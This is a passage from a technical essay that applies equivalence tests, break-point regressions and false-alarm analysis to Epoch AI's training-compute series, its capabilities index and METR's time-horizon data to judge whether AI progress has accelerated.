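Once the data are in, the analyst can test whether they exclude a bend large enough to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard method, which researchers first used to show that a cheaper drug worked as well as an existing one. Ordinary significance tests can reject a zero effect but can't support it. Researchers often ignore this limit. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a nonsignificant result.

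An equivalence test takes a bend large enough to matter, rather than no bend, as the hypothesis to reject. The analyst first fixes the smallest bend of interest, Δ, and then runs two one-sided tests, one against a change of +Δ or more and one against a change of −Δ or less. If both reject at the 5% level, the true change is probably too small to matter. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% on its own side. A forecaster who cares only about upward bends needs only the test against +Δ or more.

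The table shows four invented results for the compute series. Δ is set at 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, which would double the old slope.

| Estimated change | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.16 to 0.36 | −0.21 to 0.41 | No bend detected, and a doubling excluded |
| 0.35 | 0.09 to 0.61 | 0.04 to 0.66 | The series bent, but by less than a doubling |
| 0.70 | 0.44 to 0.96 | 0.39 to 1.01 | The series bent, possibly by a doubling or more |
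| 0.30 | −0.34 to 0.94 | −0.46 to 1.06 | Undetermined |

An ordinary test would report both the first and the last row as null results.

Δ should be the smallest bend that would change the decision at stake. If a planner would act differently on learning that compute will be ten times above trend in three years, Δ is one order of magnitude over three years, or about 0.33 orders of magnitude a year. Even if the trend is perfectly straight, the 50-model series has only a 65% chance of excluding a bend of that size at mid-period, and a 21% chance of excluding one a year before the end. The planner therefore needs better data before relying on a null result.

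Where neither theory nor costs suggest a bound, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. This is a poor rule for a trend forecast because noisier data produce a larger bound. For a break a year before the end of the data, Δ would be 1.1 orders of magnitude, and an analyst could report no meaningful bend after ruling out only a rise to 57-fold growth.

Stating Δ as a ratio also makes the test harder, because the old slope is uncertain. To exclude a doubling, the analyst can test whether the late slope minus twice the early slope is below zero, which avoids dividing one noisy estimate by another. If the series is straight and the analyst tests for a break at mid-period, this method excludes a doubling 84% of the time, compared with 99% if the analyst fixes Δ at 0.65 beforehand. Fixing Δ is reasonable if an earlier period has already established the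 old slope.

Some analysts instead wait for the result and calculate the power to detect the bend they observed. This is unreliable. In D'Angelo's example, the true power was about 75%, but a calculation from one simulated sample gave 87%, with a 95% interval from 16% to nearly 100%. A small observed bend also produces a low power figure almost automatically, and that figure adds nothing useful to the confidence interval for the bend.

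### A simulated doubling of AI progress

Ho and colleagues tested how soon their benchmark-stitching method could reveal an acceleration in capabilities. They simulated models whose capability rose in a straight line until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and then rose several times faster. The difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. In a typical set-up, they simulated 600 models over ten years, gave each one scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and discarded scores close to 0% or 100%.

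They then estimated the capabilities from the benchmark scores, as if the true values were unknown. They fitted a hinge to the frontier models, leaving the break date free, and divided the late slope by the early one. If this ratio exceeded a threshold, they counted the acceleration as detected.

The method detected a doubled slope within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The share of models that accelerated had the second-largest effect. Detection was 27% faster when all of them accelerated than when only a quarter did.

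Detection is this fast mostly because the simulation assumes little noise. In the paper's illustrative settings, capabilities scatter around the trend by 0.05 units, about one month of progress at the real rate of 0.55 units a year. In the compute example, the scatter equals nine months of growth. With the simulation's scatter, the slope-change formula gives a detection time of roughly two months for 60 models a year and a little over three months for ten, similar to what Ho and colleagues found. Their equation, as printed, also adds noise only before the acceleration. That may be a misprint, but if the later models were simulated without noise, the new slope would be easier to detect.

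By the formula, when the record before the break is long, the waiting time is proportional to (σ/d)^(2/3), where σ is the noise and d is the change of slope. An eightfold increase in noise should lengthen the wait by a factor of 8^(2/3), or 4, very close to the observed 4.1. A fourfold acceleration, whose change of slope is three times that of a doubling, should also take about half as long to detect. In the simulations it was detected only slightly faster, which Ho and colleagues call surprising. A minimum length for the late segment could account for this, since one or two models are too few to fit a new slope, however steep it is.

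### Detection speed and false alarms

Ho and colleagues ran the same procedure on artificial data with no acceleration. It falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. They therefore recommend it as a monitoring tool to flag cases for further study, not as proof of acceleration.

To compare how quickly two methods detect an acceleration, an analyst has to set both to the same false-alarm rate and then measure the delay. Otherwise, one method can look faster just because it has a lower detection threshold, which shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. A detector that signaled an acceleration every month, for example, would catch every real one within a month.

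A fixed cutoff for the slope ratio doesn't control the false-positive rate, because noise produces large ratios more easily when the late segment is short. In the 50-model compute series, with a known break date and no real change in slope, the estimated ratio exceeds 2 only 0.4% of the time if the possible break is in the middle of the series. This rises to 6% if the possible break is a year before the end, and 25% if it is six months before the end. Searching for the break date raises all three rates.

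Checking repeatedly produces more false alarms, as does trying several start dates or break dates. Vera-Valdés tested 432 successive windows of temperature data and set the threshold by simulating the largest result across all of them. With that correction and a fixed shape of curve, faster warming first became detectable in mid-2023 in one record, late 2023 in another and mid-2024 in a third. It was still not detectable in the other two by the end of 2025. Someone monitoring AI trends could set a threshold the same way, by simulating steady progress and running the whole planned sequence of checks on it.

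The false-alarm rate also limits how much an alarm can raise a forecaster's estimate of the probability of acceleration. Ho and colleagues' method has a 38% false-alarm rate, so even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of acceleration by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. An alarm from a test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate would multiply them by 16. Someone who starts at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) would end at about 40% after an alarm from Ho and colleagues' method and 80% after one from the other test.

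### The 1.95-fold result

Ho and colleagues also ran the procedure on real benchmark scores. The best-fitting break was in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, which they report as a 1.95-fold acceleration. This was below their threshold of 2, so by their rule they did not detect an acceleration, though they describe the change as noticeable.

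The gap between 1.95 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, so the near miss means little. The paper gives no confidence interval for the ratio, but its interval for the overall slope, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, allows a rough calculation. That interval implies a standard error of about 0.056. When a break is near the middle of an evenly spaced series, the standard error of the change in slope is four times that of the overall slope, or about 0.22 here. The estimated change of 0.337 is then only 1.5 standard errors from zero, even before correcting for the search over break dates. For an 80% chance of detection, the slope would have had to increase by about 0.63, nearly tripling its early value.

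On those data alone, a doubling of the pace and no change were therefore both credible. Ho and colleagues point to a similar change in METR's time horizons, whose doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024, a 1.75-fold speed-up. That agreement adds some support for a speed-up, but less than agreement between independent measures would, because the benchmarks behind the two measures may share a kink. In later analyses of the ECI, Epoch AI tests for the break with more data.

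Even a firm detection would not show that something happened in April 2024. Vera-Valdés proves that when a trend curves smoothly, a break test on a long enough series will reject a constant slope and give a date for the break, even though no sudden change occurred. Ho and colleagues call their detection method ad hoc and suggest using better ones from the time-series and sequential-testing literature.

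### The "jolting" detector

In *Jolting Technologies* (2025), the independent researcher Orban claims much better detection rates. Orban proposes that AI capabilities grow in "jolts", periods when the third derivative of capability over time is positive. Orban's detector smooths a series, estimates its derivatives and combines several measures of the pattern's shape and duration. In simulations, it found 95% of jolts with 5% false alarms at low noise, 92% with 8% at medium noise, and 85% with 15% at high noise.

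The main weakness is Orban's definition of a jolt as a positive third derivative. For steady exponential growth, e^(kt), the third derivative is k³e^(kt), which is always positive, so a rising straight line on a log scale counts as one continuous jolt. Orban notes that a positive third derivative is not enough for doubling times to shrink, but a forecaster looking for faster-than-exponential growth needs to detect shrinking doubling times. Orban also defines a dimensionless jolt measure, C‴C/(C′C″), which equals 1 for every pure exponential, so a positive value of that measure doesn't indicate a bend either.

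The detection rates are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the sizes of the simulated jolts. It labels the noise only as low, medium and high, and leaves the parameter settings to an online repository. A power of 95% could mean that the detector is sensitive or that the jolts were enormous. The false-alarm rate also triples from low noise to high, so the three detection rates aren't directly comparable. Orban acknowledges that the method still needs validation on real data. Until someone measures its false-alarm rate on steady exponential series with realistic AI noise, its failure to find a jolt would be weak evidence that a log-scale trend had not bent.

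## Test the training-compute series

The fullest published test for a bend in training compute is Epoch AI's from 2024, which fitted a straight line and three alternative curves to several versions of the series, with data up to May of that year. Epoch's later updates refit only the straight line, and no comparison of similar scope seems to cover 2025 or 2026.

### All notable models since 2010

Epoch's broadest series has 333 compute estimates for notable models. A model counts as notable if it set a benchmark record, drew more than 1,000 citations, had historical importance or reached many users. A straight line fitted to the estimates on a log scale gives compute growth of 4.1-fold a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6).

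| Curve | BIC | Resamples in which it beats the line | Chi-squared p-value against the line | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1351.9 | | | 3.27 |
| Slope change | 1358.1 | 42% | 0.011 | 3.27 |
| Jump with a new slope | 1361.3 | 46% | 0.008 | 3.28 |
| Hyperbola | 1354.5 | 24% | 0.077 | 3.24 |

The line has the best BIC, and no rival fills gaps in the data noticeably better. Epoch concluded that no rival was robustly better than steady exponential growth, but that it could not rule out an acceleration. The best-fitting slope change is upward, in December 2018, with 5.5-fold growth a year afterward. But across the resamples, the break ranges from November 2013 to October 2023, and the growth after it ranges from 3.9-fold to 107,494-fold a year. The upper figure is implausibly high because Epoch allowed a segment to contain as few as ten models, and a line fitted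 to ten models released within a few months can have almost any slope.

The series is very noisy because it mixes small academic models with the largest commercial ones. A cross-validation error of 3.27 means a typical miss of 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 65. With that much scatter, the slope-change formula implies that growth would have had to rise from about 4-fold to roughly 20-fold a year to give an 80% chance of detecting a change that began in February 2022.

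Epoch also fitted a line to only the models released after February 2022. The cutoff is the date of Epoch's previous study, so nobody chose it by looking for a bend. Estimated growth was 4.4-fold a year, almost the same as before, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8. The interval excludes a doubling of the slope from a baseline of 4.1-fold growth, which would give 17-fold growth, but it doesn't exclude a doubling from the 3.2-fold growth Epoch measured for 2010 to June 2020, which would give 10-fold.

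### Why the p-values and the BIC disagree

A p-value near 0.01 usually counts as evidence against the straight line, yet the line has a better BIC than the same two curves. The p-value and the BIC both depend on the drop in n·ln(S/n) when a bent curve replaces the line, but the BIC requires a larger drop to count against the line. The table gives the drops that Epoch's published figures imply.

| Curve | Improvement in fit | Needed for p < 0.05 | Needed to win on BIC |
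|---|---|---|---|
| Slope change | 11.2 | 7.8 | 17.4 |
| Jump with a new slope | 13.8 | 9.5 | 23.2 |
| Hyperbola | 3.1 | 3.8 | 5.8 |

The BIC adds a penalty of ln(333), or 5.8, for each extra coefficient. This penalty grows with the number of AI models in the dataset, while the chi-squared threshold stays fixed, so in a large dataset an improvement in fit can be statistically significant and still too small to lower the BIC.

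The BIC result is also less secure than the 6.2-point gap suggests. The published figures are consistent with counting three extra coefficients for the slope change, but a hinge whose date is found by search adds only two, the new slope and the date. Counting two shrinks the gap to 0.4 points, which is too small to favor either model.

The search for a break date doesn't explain the low p-value either, because the Davies bound for the slope change is about 0.008 if the models are evenly spaced and their errors are independent. Dependence between the errors could explain it, since a correlation of only 0.2 between neighbouring errors would raise the bound to about 0.05. A changing mix of models could also explain it. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from a low starting point, so if they also became a larger share of the notable models, the overall trend could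 steepen without growth accelerating in any one field.

### The largest models slowed

The result differs when Epoch keeps only models that ranked among the ten largest at release. This series grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, but a trend with a break near the start of 2018 outperforms a straight line in every resample, with slower growth after the break.

Two systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, exaggerate it. They learned the board game Go largely by playing against themselves, and in Epoch's 2024 estimates, most of their compute went into simulating those games. Epoch ran the test with and without them.

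| | With the two AlphaGo models | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| BIC advantage of a slope change over the line | 37.9 | 20.9 |
| BIC advantage of a jump with a new slope | 44.2 | 19.2 |
| Yearly growth after the slope change | 3.3-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Cross-validation error, line | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Cross-validation error, slope change | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Without the two systems, the BIC still strongly supports a slowdown, but the curve with a break predicts models left out of the fit hardly better than the line does. Epoch prefers this version. It suggests that developers spent the years to 2018 catching up with available hardware and then needed large dedicated clusters to go further, but it is not confident in this explanation.

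Training compute growth also slowed for the ten largest language models. After a break in mid-2020, around the release of OpenAI's GPT-3, it was 5.0-fold a year, compared with 10-fold a year over the whole period since June 2017. Language models had started with less compute than the field's largest models, so they could grow faster than the rest only until they reached the frontier.

These results count against an acceleration that ran through the whole period. For the top ten, the hyperbola's BIC is about 37 points worse than the line's. The results are much weaker evidence about a recent acceleration, because each of Epoch's curves allows only one break. If growth slowed in 2018 and sped up in 2023, the fit would place its break at the slowdown and leave the later change untested. To test for a recent bend, an analyst can start the series after the slowdown or fit a curve with two breaks.

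### Earlier bends, and a revised outlier

Training compute has bent sharply upward once. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that it doubled every 21 months between 1952 and 2010 and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022, so the slope more than tripled. The paper had only 19 models from before 2010, but a change this large is hard to miss with twelve years of data after it. Starting the new era in 2012 instead of 2010 barely alters the result. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), also called "AI and Compute", attributes the change to looser limits on usable compute and a greater willingness to pay for large experiments. The change was not caused by AI speeding up AI research.

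OpenAI's analysis of a small sample of well-known systems found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012, or grew about 11-fold a year. Later papers reported a slowdown. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used by the largest models doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, included only models that used at least 10% of the previous record's compute and found that a trend line with a slowdown scored 32 BIC points better than a straight one. Lohn added that compute for all models, not just the largest, might be growing more smoothly.

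Lyzhov's comparison suggested stagnation because, by the estimates of the time, GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In the table behind its later refit, Epoch AI lowered its figure for AlphaGo Zero to 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 300 times less than Lyzhov's comparison implies. Leaving out the simulated games would produce a reduction of this kind, though the table includes no explanation. With the new figure, GPT-3 used almost 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so the same comparison now suggests growth of more than 10-fold a year.

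The slowdown remains even without the outlier. The next table uses Epoch's revised figures to compare four models that each held the record when released.

| From | To | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Google's image-feature learner, July 2012 (6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP) | Google's translation system GNMT, September 2016 (6.6 × 10²¹) | 9.1-fold |
| GNMT | GPT-3, May 2020 (3.1 × 10²³) | 2.9-fold |
| GPT-3 | xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 (5.0 × 10²⁶) | 4.2-fold |

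One guessed multiplier can create or remove most of the upward bend in 2020 that the last two rows, read alone, would suggest. The GNMT figure is close to a 2018 OpenAI estimate that used this multiplier. The production system had used 100 to 1,000 times more data than the version with known training details, but had gone through it once instead of ten times. That implied 10 to 100 times more compute, so OpenAI multiplied by the geometric midpoint, 32. With a multiplier of 10, growth would be 7.0-fold before GNMT and 3.9-fold after it, and the apparent recovery since 2020 would almost vanish. With 100, growth would be 12-fold before and 2.1-fold after.

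### The series to late 2026

Epoch's later refit covers 428 notable models up to September 2025 and gives 4.7-fold growth a year (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2). The increase from 4.1 in the 2024 analysis may not reflect acceleration, because the two datasets differ in more than their end dates. Only 56 of the 428 models came out after May 2024, so Epoch must also have added at least 39 older ones. A proper comparison would refit the earlier period using the new data.

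Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The compute record has also stayed close to a simple projection from GPT-3. Fourfold yearly growth would put the largest model at 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, and fivefold growth would put it at 1.2 × 10²⁷. Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶, falls between them.

There is less evidence after that. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have reached more than 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have trained larger models without disclosing enough for an estimate. Enough hardware exists for an on-trend run. Epoch estimates that the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which could complete such a run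 in about eleven weeks at a third of their peak speed. But this doesn't show that anyone has used that capacity for a single run.

Epoch's table of notable models has many compute estimates for Chinese developers that publish their models' details, but none for GPT-5, OpenAI's o3, or any of Google's Gemini models after version 1.5, so the gaps are not random. If the missing models used more compute than the listed ones, the fitted slope is too low and could hide a bend. Only three listed models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, all released within five months of one another in 2025. Two of them are from xAI, so any claim about the frontier's slope after 2024 rests largely on one company's training runs.

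### When the largest model is no longer the best

In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Before GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

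The two stages of training explain why. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers refine it, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct solutions. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From September 2024, reasoning methods made extra post-training far more productive. In Epoch's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI lacked the time, data and experimental compute to apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale, so it applied them to a smaller model.

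This shift can bend the compute series downward at first, by lowering the total, as with GPT-5. Later it can bend the series upward, even if neither stage's growth rate rises. Suppose pre-training stays at 100 units while post-training starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold every four months, a pace that Epoch cites as one estimate. The total at four-month intervals is 101, 110, 200 and 1,100. Growth per interval rises from 9% to 82% and then to 450%, so the log-scale plot curves steeply upward. Epoch expected that post-training could not keep up this pace for much more than a year, because it would soon take up a large part of the whole budget. An analyst who finds an upward bend after 2024 should therefore fit the two stages separately, where the data allow, before looking for other causes.

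The definition of training compute also matters more than it used to. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch notes it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. The series excludes compute used to run a model after training (inference), even when longer reasoning at that stage improves the answers. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold.

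### What a straight compute line says about investment and capability

A straight line in log training compute mainly reflects rising spending. Epoch estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and that each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance as the year before. Together these give compute growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed rate. On a log scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the slope. A null result here means that developers have kept multiplying their training budgets at a steady rate. Because that requires ever larger absolute increases, a null result is not a sign of caution among investors.

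Some of the trends behind the line can't continue indefinitely. In Epoch AI's breakdown of frontier growth since 2018, the number of chips per run grew 1.7-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. If runs kept lengthening at that rate, a three-month run would become one of more than a year after four years. If they stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, the 4.2-fold annual growth in Epoch's breakdown would fall to about 2.7-fold. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, so fivefold annual growth in training compute means that the largest runs take a rapidly rising share of new supply. The line could therefore stay straight because accelerating spending offsets a slowdown elsewhere.

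The line also doesn't track a company's total investment in research. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, when its flagship model probably needed a smaller final run. If AI systems begin to run research, their demand for compute may appear first in those experiments, which the series leaves out.

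A straight line in training compute is weaker evidence about capability. Epoch observed in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by about 56 over that period. The best models improved anyway, so a straight compute line is weak evidence against feedback through software.

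Even a clear upward bend in compute would not establish that capability will grow faster. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel responded to OpenAI's finding of very fast compute growth by pointing out that extremely capable systems need not arrive sooner as a result. If a given amount of past progress took more compute than people had thought, each tenfold increase produced less progress than they had thought. Faster compute growth implies faster capability growth only if the return on each increase holds up, and the compute series does not measure that return.

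## Test capability indices and time horizons

Measures of capability reflect the return on compute and the effect of better methods, which the compute series does not capture. Published tests of these measures have found an acceleration in 2024. Evidence of a second acceleration is much weaker, partly because the tasks have become too easy to measure the best models well.

### The 2024 break in the capabilities index

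Epoch AI extended the ECI to cover 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and kept the 17 that set a record. It then compared a straight line with a hinge, trying 5,000 break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates. The best-fitting hinge breaks on 8 April 2024, when the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85.

The hinge has a BIC of 47.0 and the line has a BIC of 50.4. Epoch converts this difference to an evidence ratio of 5.7 in favor of the hinge. On AIC the ratio is 13.5. In 2,000 resamples of the records, the hinge beat the line about 80% of the time on BIC and 90% on AIC. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date.

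Epoch gives no p-value, but its published scores are enough to calculate one. If the date of the break had been known in advance, the p-value would be 0.007. The Davies correction for searching for the date raises it to about 0.04, just below the usual threshold. This assumes independent errors, and a correlation of only 0.2 between neighbouring errors would raise the p-value to about 0.11. The evidence for a break is therefore reasonable, but weaker than it appears from the resampling figures.

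The size of the break depends heavily on four old models whose scores are very uncertain.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3 to 109.5 |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 109.0 | 89.1 to 116.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | January 2022 | 110.0 | 93.9 to 127.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro, for comparison | October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.0 to 152.5 |

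Epoch's regression gives all 17 records equal weight. Its bootstrap resamples the models but keeps each score at its central estimate, so the interval of 1.3 to 3.1 omits measurement error in the scores. If the four early models were all 10 points worse than estimated, which is within their intervals, the early slope would be 12.8 points a year and the ratio would fall to about 1.2. Epoch advises caution about scores from before 2023. An acceleration also appears without those models, so the evidence that scores accelerated is stronger than the evidence for how much.

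### The smooth curve that Epoch did not test

Epoch compared the hinge only with a straight line and left tests of smooth acceleration for later work. A quadratic fitted to the same 17 records covers one form of smooth acceleration. The table also extends each curve to 3 September 2026, more than nine months after the last record.

| | Straight line | Quadratic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, points a year | 10.9 | 6.0, rising to 16.3 | 8.3, then 15.5 |
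| AIC | 48.8 | 46.1 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 48.6 | 47.0 |
| Forecast for 3 September 2026 | 159.5 | 167.6 | 166.6 |

The hinge still ranks first, but it leads the quadratic by only 1.6 points on BIC. On AIC with the small-sample correction, its lead shrinks to about 0.3 points over the quadratic and 1.6 points over the line. The t-test on the quadratic term gives a p-value of about 0.05. These data favour some kind of acceleration but don't show whether it was sudden.

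Later scores support the same conclusion. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 166. The straight line's prediction was 6.5 points too low, while both bent curves came within 2 points. Their predictions differ by only a point, which is less than the likely error in Astra's score.

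The estimated break comes five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Those models could still be the cause, because a hinge can't step upward and so may represent a later jump as an earlier change of slope. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fits separate lines to record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models, with slopes of 14 and 6 points a year. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other. Extended backward, the two lines cross in February 2024, so a jump in September could easily produce a hinge date in the spring.

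Epoch's two-line description classifies nearly every model up to February 2025 as non-reasoning, including some released after developers had begun to shift their best efforts away from the older methods. The slope of 6 may therefore understate what those methods could have achieved.

### Has the index bent again since 2024?

Epoch's September 2026 data contain 13 records set by reasoning models, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch describes this frontier as linear. It does not report a test for a second break in its analysis, but the published scores are sufficient to run one.

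October 2025 is a useful date to test because, according to thezvi, METR's review of Anthropic compared progress from March 2024 to October 2025 with progress since then. The next table shows a hinge fitted to Epoch's records with the break fixed at 1 October 2025. The second row adds two September releases, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-6 Astra at 166.

| Records used | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio | 90% interval for the ratio |
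|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, to June 2026 | 12.5 | 16.9 | 1.35 | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| 15, to September 2026 | 13.0 | 15.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.5 |

Neither row gives good evidence of a second bend, and both exclude a doubling. With all 15 records, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 6 points a year. It would probably have missed an increase of 3 points a year, or about a quarter.

The test also can't distinguish a constant slope from gentle curvature. In the quadratic fitted to the 2021–2025 records, the slope rises by 2.6 points a year each year. A quadratic fitted to the 15 reasoning records gives a rise of 1.0, with a 90% interval from −2.1 to 4.1, which includes both 0 and 2.6. The acceleration of 2024 may have been a single change or part of a gradual one that is still under way.

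These intervals are probably too narrow. Epoch's 90% interval for a recent model extends about 3 points on each side, which implies a standard error of nearly 2 points, yet the record scores scatter around their trend line by only 1.2 points. The most likely explanation is that neighbouring models share errors because they are scored on the same benchmarks. A regression can't separate a shared error that grows over time from a change in the pace of progress. The two September scores also come from a later edition of the index, in which GPT-5.6 Sol's score had risen from 161.1 to 162.

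The latest months are even less informative. At the end of August, the record of 162.5 was 2.7 points below Epoch's trend line, so an analyst might have suspected a slowdown. Three days later, Astra raised the record to slightly above the line. Epoch also publishes a range that should contain the next record with 90% probability. For a record set on 1 January 2027, the range is 166.2 to 176.4, with a central estimate of 170. If the pace of progress had doubled at the beginning of August, a record set on 1 January would be about 6 points above the central estimate, still inside the range.

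Still, the negative result means that the public frontier, as measured by the ECI, probably did not start moving twice as fast in October 2025. It provides little evidence for or against a 25% speed-up, or one that began in the late summer of 2026. It also doesn't contradict the steeper slope in Anthropic's private index, because Epoch's table has no score for Claude Mythos Preview or for the unreleased models METR saw.

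### METR's three doubling times

In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR reported three doubling times for the 50% time horizon, depending on where the trend starts.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

A steady exponential would give about the same doubling time from every start date, so the decline is some evidence of a bend. But the three figures aren't independent, because the trend from 2019 includes all the later models. Its slope averages the slow and fast periods. Each later start date drops more of the slow period, which makes the fitted line steeper.

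The 2024 start date also comes at the end of a pause. On METR's original tasks, the horizon grew from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 6.6 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024, which is less than a third of a doubling in thirteen months. A trend line fitted from 2024 therefore starts from a low base and includes all of the recovery that followed. The trend from 2019 also includes the rapid growth that led up to GPT-4.

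Using these figures to measure acceleration implicitly means choosing a break date. Dividing 196 by 89 suggests a 2.2-fold speed-up, but Epoch AI fitted a hinge to METR's horizons and found a 40% acceleration, which it dated to October 2024. The hinge's two segments must meet at the break, so the fast segment cannot start from a separate low point. Epoch's later comparison of four capability measures also found that growth in the time horizon sped up when reasoning models arrived.

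The shorter trends also include fewer models, and the newest models have the most influence on the fit and the largest errors. METR (2026) notes that errors in comparisons between models are somewhat smaller than the error bars on single models, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. This helps a trend estimate but does not remove a bias that affects only the strongest models.

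The ECI gives a rough check on the time-horizon trends. At the launch ratio of about 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, a rise of 14 points a year would double the horizon every 130 days, which matches METR's trend since 2023. The shortest trend, which doubles every 89 days, would require about 20 points a year. Either the relationship between the two measures has changed, or the shortest trend overstates the pace.

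### Four curves that fit equally well

The shape of the recent horizon trend is even harder to determine than its slope. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, fits four shapes to the results from METR's version 1.1 tasks. METR first estimates each model's horizon, then fits a trend to those estimates. The reanalysis does both at once, so its forecast includes the uncertainty about the horizons.

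Like the ECI, the model assigns an ability to every AI system, and a difficulty and a slope to every task. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task, but tasks that take equally long can differ in difficulty. Ability over time then follows one of four curves: a straight line (meaning the horizon grows exponentially), a quadratic, an S-curve, or a power law, which can accelerate or slow down.

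The analysis compares the curves by how well they predict results left out of the fit. The scores differ by at most about 6 points, and the author treats the fits as equally good, but the curves give very different forecasts.

| Curve | Mean date for a one-month horizon | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
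| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never | |

The author uses 125 years as the time horizon at which AI would take over coding under the AI Futures Project's model. The linear and quadratic fits reach that horizon more than two and a half years apart, even though the data give little reason to prefer either. Their dates for a one-month horizon are only ten months apart and have overlapping intervals, so the next year of results may not show which fit is better.

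The author also used a Bayesian analysis to fit a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. This kind of analysis starts with a prior, a range of plausible values chosen before seeing the data, and then uses the data to narrow or shift it. The horizon data barely moved the estimated date from the prior, so any singularity date from this model would come almost entirely from the analyst's assumptions.

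This null result covers only a short period. The version 1.1 results begin at about the time of the 2024 bend, so the four curves mostly describe the period after it. When the author added older AI models, the trend had a kink that no single smooth curve followed well, but the author did not fit a hinge to the extended data. Even for the recent period, the intervals are too narrow, as the author says, because the statistical model treats the human completion times as exact.

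The reanalysis also claims that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. This dispute is mainly about the level of the trend and hardly affects whether it bends, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the slope on a log scale.

### Hyperbolas

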